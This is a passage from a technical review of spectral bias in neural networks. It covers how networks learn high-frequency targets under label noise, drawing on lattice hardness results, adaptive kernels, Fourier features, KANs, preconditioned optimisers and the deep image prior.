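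Song and colleagues then turned clock data into training data for the periodic neuron. The cosine of the hand's position doesn't depend on the discarded turns, so it equals cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩) with a little noise. Suppose an efficient learner could predict these labels even slightly better than a constant does. Training it on clock data and testing it on fresh examples would then show whether the hand depended on x, because a random hand can't be predicted from x. Such a learner could therefore be used to solve the lattice problem.

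The proof places few restrictions on the learner. It may output any predictor, not just a cosine, and its error only has to be lower than a constant predictor's by a margin that shrinks as a power of 1/d. The problem stays hard even if the noise shrinks as any fixed power of 1/d. A certain kind of random noise that depends on x is enough to make it hard, without an adversary. The argument covers any periodic function without abrupt jumps, not only the cosine.

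This limit would also apply to a network that learned every frequency at the same speed, and to a method that used no network or no gradients, so spectral bias can't be its cause.

The theorem is about how the difficulty grows with d, so it doesn't make every fast wave hard to learn. With two inputs, a search over a few thousand directions takes a moment. The hardness of the periodic neuron also depends on the lattice assumption, specifically for unstructured lattices. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which have additional algebraic regularity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for their security.

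### Labels accurate to thousands of decimal places

Song and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for the same problem without noise. It needs only d + 1 examples, one more than you would need to find w if the labels were the positions ⟨w, x⟩.

A label fixes the phase of the wave at x, except for its sign and the number of whole cycles. So for each example,

γ⟨w, x_i⟩ = ±p_i + K_i

where p_i is known, and the sign and the whole number K_i are not. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, which means that there are numbers μ_i, easily computed, for which Σ μ_i x_i = 0. Multiplying each equation by its μ_i and adding them up removes w:

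Σ μ_i (±p_i + K_i) = 0.

The only unknowns left are integers. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, a classic lattice method, can find them, and solving a set of linear equations then gives w.

The method needs extremely precise labels, because many wrong choices of integers make the sum almost zero. Song and colleagues proved that it works if the noise is at most exp(−(d log d)³). For d = 10, that means labels correct to about 5,300 decimal places, far more than any measured data have. They conjecture that the problem remains hard over a wide range of noise levels between this one and the hard level.

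Earlier proofs show that gradient-based methods fail on these functions even when the labels are exact. Another efficient method can learn the functions from exact labels, so in that case the failure is specific to gradient descent and similar methods. With a realistic amount of noise, probably every efficient method fails.

### How the number of modes affects the need for examples

Many high-frequency targets are much easier to learn than the periodic neuron, because the list of candidate waves is manageable. For these targets, a better kernel can reduce the number of examples needed.

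Roman, Todorovski and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of spectral learning under noise*, studied how much noise such a fit can stand. They expand a function in a fixed list of modes and use a sparse regression, which sets most coefficients to zero. The errors in the coefficients become as large as the signal when the noise has a standard deviation of about

σ* = S √(n/p)

where S² is the sum of the squared coefficients and p is the number of modes in use. Their tests with several families of modes, in one and two dimensions, matched the formula.

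In the earlier example of the track with 1,000 thermometers, noise variance 1 and the strong wave at frequency 40, the squared coefficients are 1, 0.25 and 0.25 at frequencies 1, 5 and 40. S is therefore 1.22, and σ* is about 22 for a method that fits only the three true modes. For a method that has to fit all 80 modes up to frequency 40, σ* is 4.3. The figure of 22 is optimistic because it assumes that the regression still picks the right three modes out of 1,000 candidates when the noise is that strong, and it wouldn't.

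### When the kernel adapts to the target

A fixed kernel's ranking of its modes does not depend on the labels. This is why, on this problem, the network had an excess error of 0.112 even when stopped at the best time, compared with 0.006 for someone who knew the frequencies. *Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model* (Li and Lin, 2025) analyses a model that keeps the kernel's modes but trains their eigenvalues, so the ranking can change during training.

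The model's coefficient for each mode is a product g = a·b of two trained numbers. The kernel's eigenvalue for that mode is a², which starts at λ, and b starts at zero. If ĉ is the coefficient estimated from the readings and the modes don't interfere, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(ĉ − g), db/dt = a(ĉ − g).

These equations imply that a² − b² always equals λ, and so

dg/dt = √(λ² + 4g²) (ĉ − g).

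With a fixed kernel, the factor in front would be λ throughout. Here it starts at λ and rises towards 2|ĉ| as the model fits the mode. Progress therefore speeds up further progress, and a mode with a small eigenvalue and a large coefficient is half learned after a time of about

ln(4|ĉ|/λ) / (2|ĉ|).

The starting eigenvalue now appears only inside a logarithm. For the strong wave at frequency 40, λ is 1/1,600 and ĉ is about 0.5, so the model has learned half of the wave by t ≈ 8. A fixed kernel takes until t ≈ 1,100 to learn as much.

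The noise modes speed up much less. With 1,000 thermometers, a typical noise coefficient is 0.03. By t = 12, when the model has learned 98% of the strong wave, the wave's learning speed has grown more than 1,500-fold, while that of a typical noise mode with the same starting eigenvalue has grown by about 30%. The excess error is then about 0.009, one-twelfth of the lowest that early stopping can reach with the fixed kernel. Most of this error comes from noise in the low-frequency modes, which start with large eigenvalues.

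Li and Lin proved a general version of this behaviour that allows the modes to interfere. If a mode has clear signal, its eigenvalue grows to match the size of the signal. If a mode has little signal and its eigenvalue starts small, the eigenvalue stays within a slowly growing factor of its starting value. A mode counts as having clear signal only if its coefficient exceeds the noise level by a logarithmic factor.

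That condition matters for the weak wave, whose coefficient is 0.1, about three times the typical noise coefficient. The model learns half of it only at t ≈ 32. Among 1,000 modes, a few will contain noise nearly as large as this wave, and the model learns those modes faster too. Adaptation helps the model learn a strong high-frequency wave sooner, but it can't separate a weak wave from noise of similar size.

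The adaptive model's error also falls faster with more data. Li and Lin rank the target's coefficients by size and assume that the j-th largest shrinks as j^(−(p+1)/2) and sits at position j^q in the kernel's order. A larger q means that the kernel's order matches the target less well. With n samples, the fixed kernel's error falls as n^(−p/(p+q)) and the adaptive model's as n^(−p/(p+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With p = 2 and q = 4, cutting the error to a quarter takes 64 times as much data for the fixed kernel and 8 times as much for the adaptive model.

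The same reasoning applies to a function of ten inputs that depends on only one of them. If the function has two well-behaved derivatives, a fixed kernel that treats all ten inputs alike needs 128 times as much data to cut the error to a quarter, while the adaptive model needs about 6 times as much.

The adaptive model also makes the stopping time easier to choose. The best time for a fixed kernel depends on the unknown p and q, while the adaptive model can always stop at a time proportional to √n. It still tends to overfit noise in modes with large starting eigenvalues. Li and Lin showed that replacing the product of two numbers with a longer product, a simple stand-in for a deeper network, reduces this overfitting.

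### Measuring how well a kernel suits a target

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, quantify the improvement. They order the modes from largest to smallest eigenvalue and define the effective span dimension as the smallest K for which the signal outside the first K modes is at most Kσ²/n. For the class of all targets whose effective span dimension is at most K, the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee is of order Kσ²/n.

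For the strong wave at frequency 40, a fixed kernel with λ_k = 1/k² has an effective span dimension of about 80, since the wave ranks after nearly all the modes at lower frequencies. This corresponds to an error of about 0.08. In the adaptive model at t = 12, the learned eigenvalues are about 1.6 for the wave at frequency 1 and 0.5 for the waves at frequencies 5 and 40. Only one noise mode, the cosine at frequency 1, still ranks above any of these waves, so the same target now has an effective span dimension of 4, which puts it in a much easier class.

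Huang and colleagues simulated 5,000 modes, of which 15 carried signal. When the starting order of the modes already suited the target, training changed almost nothing. The worse the starting order was, the more the effective span dimension fell during training. Deeper versions of the model took longer to start improving but ended with a lower effective span dimension.

Their theorem is weaker than the simulation results. It guarantees only that the dimension will not increase between an earlier time and a chosen later one, and it requires every mode to have either clearly strong or clearly weak signal. It also does not cover cases where too many strong modes start far down the ranking.

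Both analyses keep the modes fixed, whereas a real network's modes change during training. Huang and colleagues also defined their measure for changing modes and tried it on a deep linear network, but there is still no general theorem.

Reordering a list can't make the periodic neuron learnable either. The list would need an entry for each of the neuron's more than 10^100 distinguishable waves, and the model would have to train a separate eigenvalue for each one.

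### Data on a winding curve

The periodic neuron is hard to learn partly because its inputs spread out in all d directions. If the inputs lay along a single curve, the labels would be a function of one variable, the position on the curve, and a learner could fit that function without finding w. Whether a network could fit it easily would depend on the shape of the curve.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this with flower-shaped curves in the plane. As z runs from 0 to 1, the curve goes once around the centre at a distance of 1 + ½ sin(2πLz), where L is the number of petals. L = 0 gives a circle. They placed 1,000 points along each curve and labelled them with a sum of ten sine waves in z, at frequencies from 20 to 200. The labels stayed the same for every L, and the network received only the two coordinates of each point.

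The more petals the curve had, the weaker the spectral bias and the lower the training error. In a second test, the network classified points by whether a single sine wave was above or below a threshold, using wave frequencies from 50 to 400 and curves with up to 20 petals. Accuracy also rose with the number of petals.

This happens because a network's spectral bias concerns frequency in its input space, which can be much lower than frequency along the curve. If the network's output oscillates with k cycles per unit of distance in the plane, and the curve passes through the plane at speed v, then the output along the curve has up to kv cycles per unit of z. A circle of radius 1 is 6.3 units long, so a wave with 200 cycles around it has 32 cycles per unit of distance. The flower with 20 petals is about 41 units long, so the same wave has only 5 cycles per unit, and the network can fit the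 same labels with a much lower-frequency function.

Measuring distance along the curve exaggerates the benefit a little, because the sides of neighbouring petals lie close together and may need different labels. Even so, a target can be a high-frequency function of the variable that generated the data and a fairly smooth function of the network's inputs.

Training data on the curve don't determine how a network classifies the rest of the plane. Rahaman and colleagues trained the same network twice on the 20-petal flower from different starting weights. Both versions classified the points on the curve almost perfectly, but their classifications differed over large regions elsewhere. A network that is accurate on the curve may therefore misclassify inputs that measurement error has pushed off it.

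### Sinusoidal networks that output almost nothing

Using sine waves instead of ReLU as the activation function is a popular way to help a network learn fast variation. Engineers store sounds and images in these sinusoidal networks by training them to return the loudness at a given time or the colour at a given position. Chandravamsi, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, found that these networks can fail completely when the target contains almost no low frequencies.

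One target was an audio clip of 150,000 samples dominated by high frequencies. After 30,000 passes through the data, a standard sinusoidal network returned values close to zero for the whole clip. The network's peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels each time the mean squared error falls by a factor of 10, was 13.4 decibels. Four other designs also converged to an output of zero. Larger networks and different learning-rate schedules didn't solve the problem, and rescaling the inputs by a factor of 30,000 raised the ratio only to about 23.5 decibels.

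The network had enough parameters and examples, and the labels contained no noise. Chandravamsi and colleagues added random numbers to the starting weights of the first two layers, scaling the numbers according to the target's average frequency. The same architecture, still with 149,185 parameters, then reached 62.7 decibels, with a squared error about 85,000 times smaller.

The sinusoidal network missed even the weak low-frequency parts of the clip, which were well within the range it could represent. A fixed kernel can't explain this failure. It fits each mode independently, so fast waves in the target would not prevent the network from learning the slow ones.

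Chandravamsi and colleagues trained a sinusoidal network on two artificial signals, each made of three sine waves, and measured how strongly the kernel responded to each frequency during training. One signal had waves at 25%, 50% and 75% of the highest frequency that the samples could determine, and the other had waves at 85%, 90% and 95%. For the lower-frequency signal, the response grew and the network fitted the waves, but for the higher-frequency one, the response shrank steadily and the output stayed near zero.

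A kernel that changes during training doesn't always improve. In Li and Lin's model, each mode can speed up only by fitting its own signal. In a real network, all the modes share the same weights, so updates that shrink the output towards zero can weaken every mode at once, and training longer doesn't restore them.

The starting weights matter less when the target contains low frequencies. On a recording of Bach, the standard sinusoidal network reached 59.4 decibels and the version with altered starting weights reached 60.5. Averaged over eleven clips, most of them richer in high frequencies, the standard network reached 34.8 decibels and the altered version reached 64.5.

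## What happens to noise when the bias is reduced

Engineers who need a network to capture fine detail often change its inputs, activation functions or optimiser so that it learns high frequencies sooner. Independent noise is spread evenly across all frequencies, so these changes also make the network fit the high-frequency noise sooner.

Early stopping can separate signal from noise only if they lie in modes that train at different speeds. If a network learned all 1,000 modes of the track with 1,000 thermometers at the same speed, stopping it at any time would keep the same share s of every coefficient. The excess error would be (1 − s)²S² + s²σ², where S² is the sum of the true squared coefficients. With the strong wave at frequency 40, S² is 1.5 and σ² is 1, so the best share is 60% and the lowest possible error is 0.60, compared with 0.112 under the 1/k² law. With the weak wave, the lowest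 error is 0.56 at equal speeds and 0.026 under the 1/k² law.

Real methods usually speed up some frequencies and leave others slow, so what they do to noise depends on where the speed-up ends.

### Random Fourier features

A coordinate network takes a position and returns the value of something there, such as the colour of an image. Plain ReLU networks do this badly and produce blurred pictures. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replaced the position x with a long list of waves, a_j cos(2πb_j x) and a_j sin(2πb_j x), and fed the list to the network. Because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the similarity between two encoded positions is

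Σ_j a_j² cos(2πb_j(x − x′)).

The b_j are therefore the frequencies in this similarity, and the a_j² are their strengths. The layers above add other frequencies, but a wider spread of b_j still makes the eigenvalues of the whole network's kernel fall more slowly. Tancik and colleagues set every a_j to 1 and draw the b_j at random. They found that the standard deviation s of the distribution matters much more than its shape.

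The table gives a rough picture of how s affects noise, for 1,000 thermometers with the strong wave at frequency 40. It assumes that the eigenvalue at frequency k is exp(−k²/2s²), the form that Combette and colleagues derived for certain deep, wide networks. The unit of time is the learning time of the constant, and training stops at t = 1,000, when the network has learned 63% of the wave at a frequency of about 3.7 × s.

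| Scale s | Cutoff | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.498 | 0.007 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.272 |
| 12 | 45 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 30 | 112 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 100 | 372 | 0 | 0.736 | 0.736 |

At s = 12, the error is lower than the 0.112 that the best-stopped network reaches under the 1/k² law, because the Gaussian spectrum cuts off more sharply. But that value of s must first be found, and it suits only this target. With the weak wave, s = 12 gives an error of 0.088, whereas a network with s = 2 would reach about 0.025.

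The scale mostly sets the cutoff, as the stopping time does in an ordinary network, and changing the training time can't make up for a badly chosen scale. Doubling the training time at s = 12 moves the cutoff only from about 45 to 47, whereas under the 1/k² law it would raise the cutoff by 41%. At s = 3, learning frequency 40 would take about 10^38 times as long as learning the constant.

Tancik and colleagues saw both underfitting and overfitting in an experiment with no label noise. They took 32 evenly spaced samples of a random one-dimensional function whose higher frequencies were weaker, and trained a four-layer ReLU network with 1,024 units per layer. The encoding contained every frequency j up to 16 with strength 1/j^p, so a smaller p gave the high frequencies more weight. The training error fell steadily as p shrank, but the error on points between the samples was lowest at p = 1.

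The overfitting here was aliasing. A network with too much weight on high frequencies fits the 32 samples with a curve that wiggles between them. A scale that is too wide therefore does harm even with perfect labels, and label noise adds to it. In images, the harm looks like noise whether or not the labels are noisy. *Using Gradient to Boost the Generalization Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes wider distributions as giving sharper pictures up to a point, and very wide ones as giving grainy pictures.

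### Fast waves in the starting weights

Coordinate networks can also fit high-frequency detail by using Gaussian or sine activation functions. Ramasinghe, Mac Donald and colleagues (2023), in *How Much does Initialization Affect Generalization?*, fitted ReLU, Gaussian and sine networks of increasing depth to eight widely spaced samples of 3 sin(0.4πx) + 5 sin(0.2πx), a sum of two slow waves. The ReLU networks produced a smooth curve through the points at every depth, but the curves from the Gaussian and sine networks became more erratic between the points as depth increased.

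The erratic networks already had high-frequency components before training, and each extra layer added more. In any network, components of high enough frequency train arbitrarily slowly, so they remain in the function while training adjusts the lower frequencies.

Suppose the network's starting output on the track contains a wave at frequency 1,040 with a squared coefficient of 0.1. At the 1,000 thermometers, this wave has the same values as one at frequency 40. The network removes the mismatch by adding a wave of the opposite sign, almost entirely at frequency 40. The training error is now zero, but the output contains both the original fast wave and the false slow one, which together add about 0.2 to the excess error. This error is as large as corrupted labels would cause, although every label is correct.

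The starting weights matter as well as the activation function. When Ramasinghe and colleagues started a Gaussian network from much smaller random weights, it began without high frequencies and found the smooth solution. Smaller weights are a drawback for anyone who chose the activation to fit high-frequency detail, since Chandravamsi and colleagues got their network to fit the audio clip by adding random numbers to the starting weights.

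Image classifiers did worse after first training on shuffled labels, but those tests did not show whether the damage had anything to do with frequency. To check this, Ramasinghe and colleagues first trained two networks on a fixed swap of labels. This seems to mean that whole classes traded names, so similar images still had similar labels.

| First training stage | ResNet-18 | ConvMixer |
|---|---|---|
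| none | 82.4% | 86.7% |
| swapped labels | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| shuffled labels | 69.0% | 49.3% |

So wrong labels did little harm when they followed a pattern, and a lot when they didn't. That fits the frequency explanation, although Ramasinghe and colleagues say they can't rule out other effects.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An ordinary network has a weight on each connection and a fixed activation function at each unit. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a trainable function of one variable on each connection, and its units only add their inputs. These functions are usually sums of B-splines, which are smooth bumps centred on the points of a grid, each with a trainable height.

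*On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (Wang, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) analysed a KAN with a single layer, whose output is a sum of bumps. Each bump overlaps only its neighbours, so changing one bump's height hardly affects the rest of the function. The paper concluded that the ratio between the learning times of the slowest and fastest modes doesn't grow as the grid becomes finer. For the simplest bumps, triangles on a circular grid, the ratio is 3. For the 500 frequencies of the track, the 1/k² law gives a ratio of 250,000. *Singularity Formation* (2026), a review that includes the same analysis, notes that the corresponding ratio for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width n grows like n⁴, so doubling the width multiplies it by 16.

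A layer with G bumps can only produce waves up to about frequency G/2, and it learns nearly all of them at a similar speed. After full training on n thermometers with noise variance σ², it has fitted about Gσ²/n of noise. With 1,000 thermometers and σ² = 1, that is 0.02 for 20 bumps and 0.2 for 200. Representing a wave at frequency 40 takes more than 80 bumps, so the layer fits at least 0.08 of noise, the same as a sharp filter at that frequency. The number of bumps determines how much noise the layer fits, and stopping early helps much less than it does for a ReLU network.

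Wang and colleagues found less spectral bias in KANs than in ordinary networks on sums of waves, random functions of several variables and a differential equation with a rapidly varying solution. They used this to explain why KANs are more prone to fitting noise, which others had observed earlier. A coarser grid brings some of the bias back and reduces overfitting. To remedy slow learning, they instead refine the grid, training on a coarse one first and then continuing on a finer one.

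The evidence on noisy data is mixed. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) list one comparison in which KANs generalised worse than ordinary networks, and another in which they did at least as well on noisy functions but no better on non-smooth ones. They warn that results depend heavily on which functions replace the B-splines, and that even careful comparisons contradict one another. If the grid determines how much noise a KAN fits, we should expect some disagreement, since a grid that is harmless with 100,000 examples can be very harmful with 500.

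The analysis of flat learning speeds also assumes that the inputs are independent. In forecasting they aren't, because the inputs are consecutive past values of one series. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* derives approximate bounds for this case. The ratio of longest to shortest learning time is at least half the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. With three past values and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, those eigenvalues are 2.50 and 0.14, so the ratio of learning times is at least 8.7. With a correlation of 0.1, the bound falls below 1, so equal speeds are possible.

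The accompanying experiments trained KANs on artificial 5,000-step series with correlations from 0.1 to 0.8. As the correlation rose, the networks kept learning the slow part of the target but lost the two faster parts. With 15 past values as input, they almost failed to learn the faster parts. However, the slow part depended on averages of neighbouring values, which vary a lot in correlated series, while the faster parts depended on differences between neighbouring values, which vary little. Some of the failure is therefore due to the direction in input space rather than the frequency.

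Applying a cosine transform to the inputs, then rescaling each one to the same variance, removed most of the effect and cut the test error about tenfold in the three-value case. The added label noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so these runs don't show whether the returning bias would have protected against a noisier target.

### Optimisers that even out learning speeds

Rescaling the inputs changes the learning speeds before training begins. A preconditioner changes them at every step by multiplying the gradient by a matrix P before updating the weights. In plain gradient descent, P is the identity matrix. In natural gradient descent, P is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the model's predictions.

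In linear regression, this matrix is the covariance of the input features. On the track, a linear model whose features are the modes scaled by √λ_k learns mode k at speed λ_k under plain gradient descent. Feature k has variance λ_k, so natural gradient descent divides that mode's speed by λ_k, and every mode trains equally fast.

*When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods after full training on noisy labels, in linear models with more weights than examples. It splits the excess error into variance, which comes from the noise, and bias, which comes from signal the model has not learned.

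Natural gradient descent has the lowest variance of any preconditioner in a broad class. With γ weights per example, its variance is σ²/(γ − 1). The learnability formulas give the same answer because, for a fixed total learnability, the sum of squared learnabilities and therefore the factor E₀ are smallest when all modes are equally learnable, which happens when they have the same eigenvalue.

When all modes are equally learnable, the model also recovers the same small share of each one. Suppose there are 10,000 modes and 1,000 thermometers at random positions, again with noise variance 1 and three true waves whose squared coefficients add up to 1.5. The table uses the formulas for random positions to compare two targets. The usual target has waves at frequencies 1, 5 and 40, and the other has all its waves near frequency 4,500.

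| Target | Method | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow waves | gradient descent | 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| slow waves | natural gradient | 1.35 | 0.11 | 1.46 |
| fast waves | gradient descent | 3.10 | 1.09 | 4.20 |
| fast waves | natural gradient | 1.35 | 0.11 | 1.46 |

Natural gradient descent fits a tenth as much noise as plain gradient descent, but it misses 90% of the signal, whatever the signal's frequency. When the signal consists of slow waves, plain gradient descent is better until the noise variance reaches about 1.4. At that point, predicting zero does as well as either method, with an error of 1.5. When the signal consists of fast waves, plain gradient descent does worse than predicting zero, because the signal it can't fit disturbs its other estimates just as noise would.

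Amari and colleagues proved the general version. Plain gradient descent has the lowest bias when the target's true weights are about the same size in every direction. Each weight adds power to the function in proportion to the variance of its feature, so such a target has most of its power in the strong, low-frequency modes. Natural gradient descent has the lowest bias when the weights are larger in the weak directions, by just enough to give every mode equal power. Between these two kinds of target is a crossover point where both methods have the same bias. The bias is lowest overall if each mode's learning speed is proportional to the target's expected power in that mode, which nobody knows in advance.

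These results show that a bias towards low frequencies protects against noise only while training is incomplete. After full training, a strongly biased network leaves much of the noise concentrated in a limited number of slow modes. A flat spectrum spreads the noise out best, although it makes early stopping ineffective. The narrow spikes that let some interpolating networks overfit harmlessly depend on the same spreading.

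Early stopping can therefore change which optimizer has the lower error. Amari and colleagues proved that the variance grows throughout training for every preconditioner they considered. They also gave examples in which plain gradient descent had the lower error with early stopping, even though natural gradient descent had the lower error at the end of training.

They also tested the predictions on small ReLU networks that learned to copy another network's outputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. As they added noise to those outputs, both methods' errors rose, but plain gradient descent's rose faster. The other method's advantage depends on a good estimate of the Fisher matrix for the whole population of inputs, which they made using up to 100,000 extra unlabelled images. In linear models, a matrix calculated only from the training examples leads to the same final solution as plain gradient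 descent. With fewer extra images, the networks' results also moved towards those of gradient descent. Many practical optimisers use only training examples, so they may not share this resistance to noise.

### When the signal lies in a weak direction

In *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) tested the role of the target's direction in networks whose features change during training. They preconditioned the first layer with the inputs' covariance matrix raised to a power p. Setting p = 0 gives plain gradient descent, p = −1 treats all input directions equally, and values below −1 favour the directions in which the inputs vary least.

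Their inputs had ten coordinates, with variances of either 10 or 0.1. The label depended on only one coordinate, which was either the only one with a large variance or the only one with a small variance. They trained a two-layer network on 200 examples with noisy labels. Larger values of p gave lower test errors and less overfitting when the label depended on the high-variance coordinate, and smaller values did so when it depended on the low-variance one. The gap between good and bad choices of p widened as the noise increased.

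In a second experiment, on misleading features, Yoshida and Nitanda added faint noise to images of handwritten digits, with a different pattern for each class, so that a network could classify them by the digit or by the noise. All the optimisers scored close to 100% on held-out images of the same kind, so those scores couldn't be used to choose between them. When the test images broke the link between noise and class, plain gradient descent beat the second-order optimisers, which behave roughly like p = −1. When the test images broke the link between digit and class instead, the ranking reversed.

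### Preconditioning with early stopping

A preconditioner can partly equalise the speeds at which modes train. Amari and colleagues analysed one that divides by λ_k + α, where λ_k is the eigenvalue of mode k and α is a constant, so mode k trains at speed λ_k/(λ_k + α). With λ_k = 1/k² and α = 1/1,600, frequency 40 takes about twice as long to train as frequency 1, rather than 1,600 times as long. Frequency 400 takes about 100 times as long.

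On the track with the strong wave, this method reaches an excess error of about 0.12 at t = 3, while plain gradient descent reaches its minimum of 0.112 at about t = 2,100. The method removes the bias among the frequencies that contain signal but keeps it at higher frequencies, so most of the noise is still learned slowly. Amari and colleagues proved that, for suitable α, this method reaches the optimal rate in a number of steps proportional to log n. Plain gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n, which is n^(2/3) for a matched target under the 1/k² law.

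Preconditioning can also strengthen the bias. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Yang and Li, 2024) presents a preconditioner that raises every eigenvalue to the power s + 2, where s is at least 1. On the track, this would make the 1/k² law at least as steep as 1/k⁶, so frequency 40 would take at least 4 billion times as long to learn as frequency 1.

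Surprisingly, this lowers the best error on both versions of the track, to 0.022 with the weak wave and 0.093 with the strong one. A steeper spectrum has a sharper cutoff, so at the best stopping time it lets in less of the noise just above the highest frequency worth learning. However, the strong wave would need about 9 billion units of time.

Yang and Li proved that a wide two-layer network trained this way and stopped early reaches the optimal rate for very smooth targets, whose power lies overwhelmingly in the leading modes. For ten input dimensions and s = 1, the error falls as about n^(−0.77), compared with n^(−0.53) for ordinary matched targets. Most of that gain comes from the targets being easier, because plain gradient descent is already guaranteed the same power of n on them, and the preconditioner improves that guarantee only by a logarithmic factor.

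### Spectral gradient descent

Spectral gradient descent is an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser for training large networks. The gradient for a layer of weights is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Spectral gradient descent sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to 1, so that strong and weak patterns change the weights equally. "Spectral" here refers to these singular values, not to frequency.

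In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) studied how equalising these strengths affects the fit of wrong labels. Each input in their model is a matrix, the sum of a signal S, whose sign gives the true class, and a random pattern unique to that example, which they call a shortcut. A classifier can use the shortcut to memorise a flipped label. The shortcuts either lie along one common direction ("collapsed") or point in many directions ("dispersed").

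One simulation used 100 examples, 45% of them with flipped labels, and shortcuts 125 times as strong as the signal. Spectral gradient descent and plain gradient descent both fitted every training label after the first step. With collapsed shortcuts, spectral gradient descent classified new inputs almost perfectly, while plain gradient descent was close to guessing. With dispersed shortcuts, plain gradient descent did much better.

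The first step explains the collapsed case. Flipped labels cancel most of the signal in the gradient, leaving it with a strength of 0.1, while the 100 shortcuts merge into one pattern of strength 12.5. Plain gradient descent keeps this 125-to-1 ratio, but spectral gradient descent gives both patterns a strength of 1. In the spectral classifier, a new input's own shortcut shifts the output by about 0.4, so it rarely overturns the signal of 1.

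Dispersed shortcuts don't merge, so each of the 100 patterns gets a strength of 1. This does no harm at first, but training keeps adding weight to the examples that the classifier fits worst. Eventually the correct and flipped labels carry equal weight, and their contributions to the signal almost cancel. By the formula of Braun and colleagues, the signal's strength relative to the shortcuts falls from 1 after the first step to about 0.003, which is low enough that the classifier gets about 40% of new inputs wrong. If the shortcuts are exactly perpendicular, the signal disappears and the classifier does no better than chance.

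Stopping after one step avoids this decline, even though the classifier has already fitted every wrong label by then. Training error can't be used to decide when to stop here, because it is zero from the first step. The model is a linear classifier trained on all its data at once, and Braun and colleagues leave practical versions of Muon and nonlinear networks to future work.

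## Image denoising and diffusion models

People who train networks to restore damaged photographs or generate new ones rely on the networks learning some things sooner than others. A network trained to fit a single noisy photograph produces a cleaner version of it if training stops in time. A network trained to remove noise from thousands of photographs can generate new ones, but if training goes on for too long, it starts to reproduce the photographs it was trained on.

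### The deep image prior

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) trained a convolutional network with two million parameters and random starting weights to output a single picture from a fixed block of random numbers, using no other data. The paper compared four target pictures, which were a photograph, the same photograph with random noise added, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network fitted the photograph and its noisy version much faster than the shuffled photograph and the pure noise.

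A network that is slow to fit noise can be used to remove it. When a network is trained to reproduce a noisy photograph, its output comes close to the clean photograph before it matches the noisy one. Ulyanov and colleagues tested this on nine colour photographs with a noise standard deviation of 25 on a 0 to 255 brightness scale. The noisy photographs had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20.2 decibels. After 1,800 training steps, the network's output reached 29.2 decibels, which means its squared error was about an eighth of that in the noisy photographs. Averaging the outputs of the last steps and of two separate runs raised the ratio to 31.0. CBM3D, a leading method that also needs no training data, reached 31.4.

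They also trained a network on a photograph damaged by JPEG compression. After 2,400 steps, its output lacked the blocky patterns and halos that compression had caused, but after 50,000 steps it reproduced them.

A photograph is a function of position, sampled at each pixel. A network trained to fit this function has to fit the frequencies of the image. Independent pixel noise has the same expected power at every frequency, while the power of a natural photograph drops steeply as frequency rises. A network that fits low frequencies first will therefore fit most of the photograph before most of the noise.

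Measurements support this account. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) tracked the output during training and found that the network fitted lower frequencies first, so early stopping behaved like a low-pass filter. *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Shi, Mettes and colleagues, 2021) compared the output with the target in separate frequency bands and found that the network learned the low bands faster and better.

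### Why a convolutional network fits slow patterns first

The input to the network is random numbers, so information about which pixels are neighbours has to come from the architecture. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, traced it to one component, the fixed filter that smooths an image when a network enlarges it.

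Researchers fitted two kinds of convolutional network to a medical test image and to pure noise. The network with fixed filters fitted the image much faster than the noise. The network with trainable filters fitted the image only slightly faster, and the difference vanished as the network grew.

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi then analysed a network with one hidden layer whose output is a row of n values with its two ends joined, like the readings around the circular track. Each hidden channel is a row of trainable numbers. The network smooths each channel with the fixed filter, applies ReLU and adds up the channels. Because of the smoothing, every trainable number affects a neighbourhood of output values, and a correction at one value moves its neighbours in the same direction. They proved that, for a wide enough network, the modes are approximately sine and cosine waves and their eigenvalues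 depend only on the filter. A wider filter concentrates the eigenvalues more strongly on low frequencies.

Their main theorem concerns a signal made up entirely of the p slowest modes, with independent noise of variance σ² on each value. Training stops when the network has fitted a share √(p/n) of the next mode. The bound on the noise then comes from two sums:

- The p signal modes have taken in at most all of their noise, which is pσ²/n.
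- Each remaining mode has taken in at most a share √(p/n) of its coefficient, and so at most p/n of its noise variance σ²/n. There are fewer than n such modes, so together they add less than another pσ²/n.

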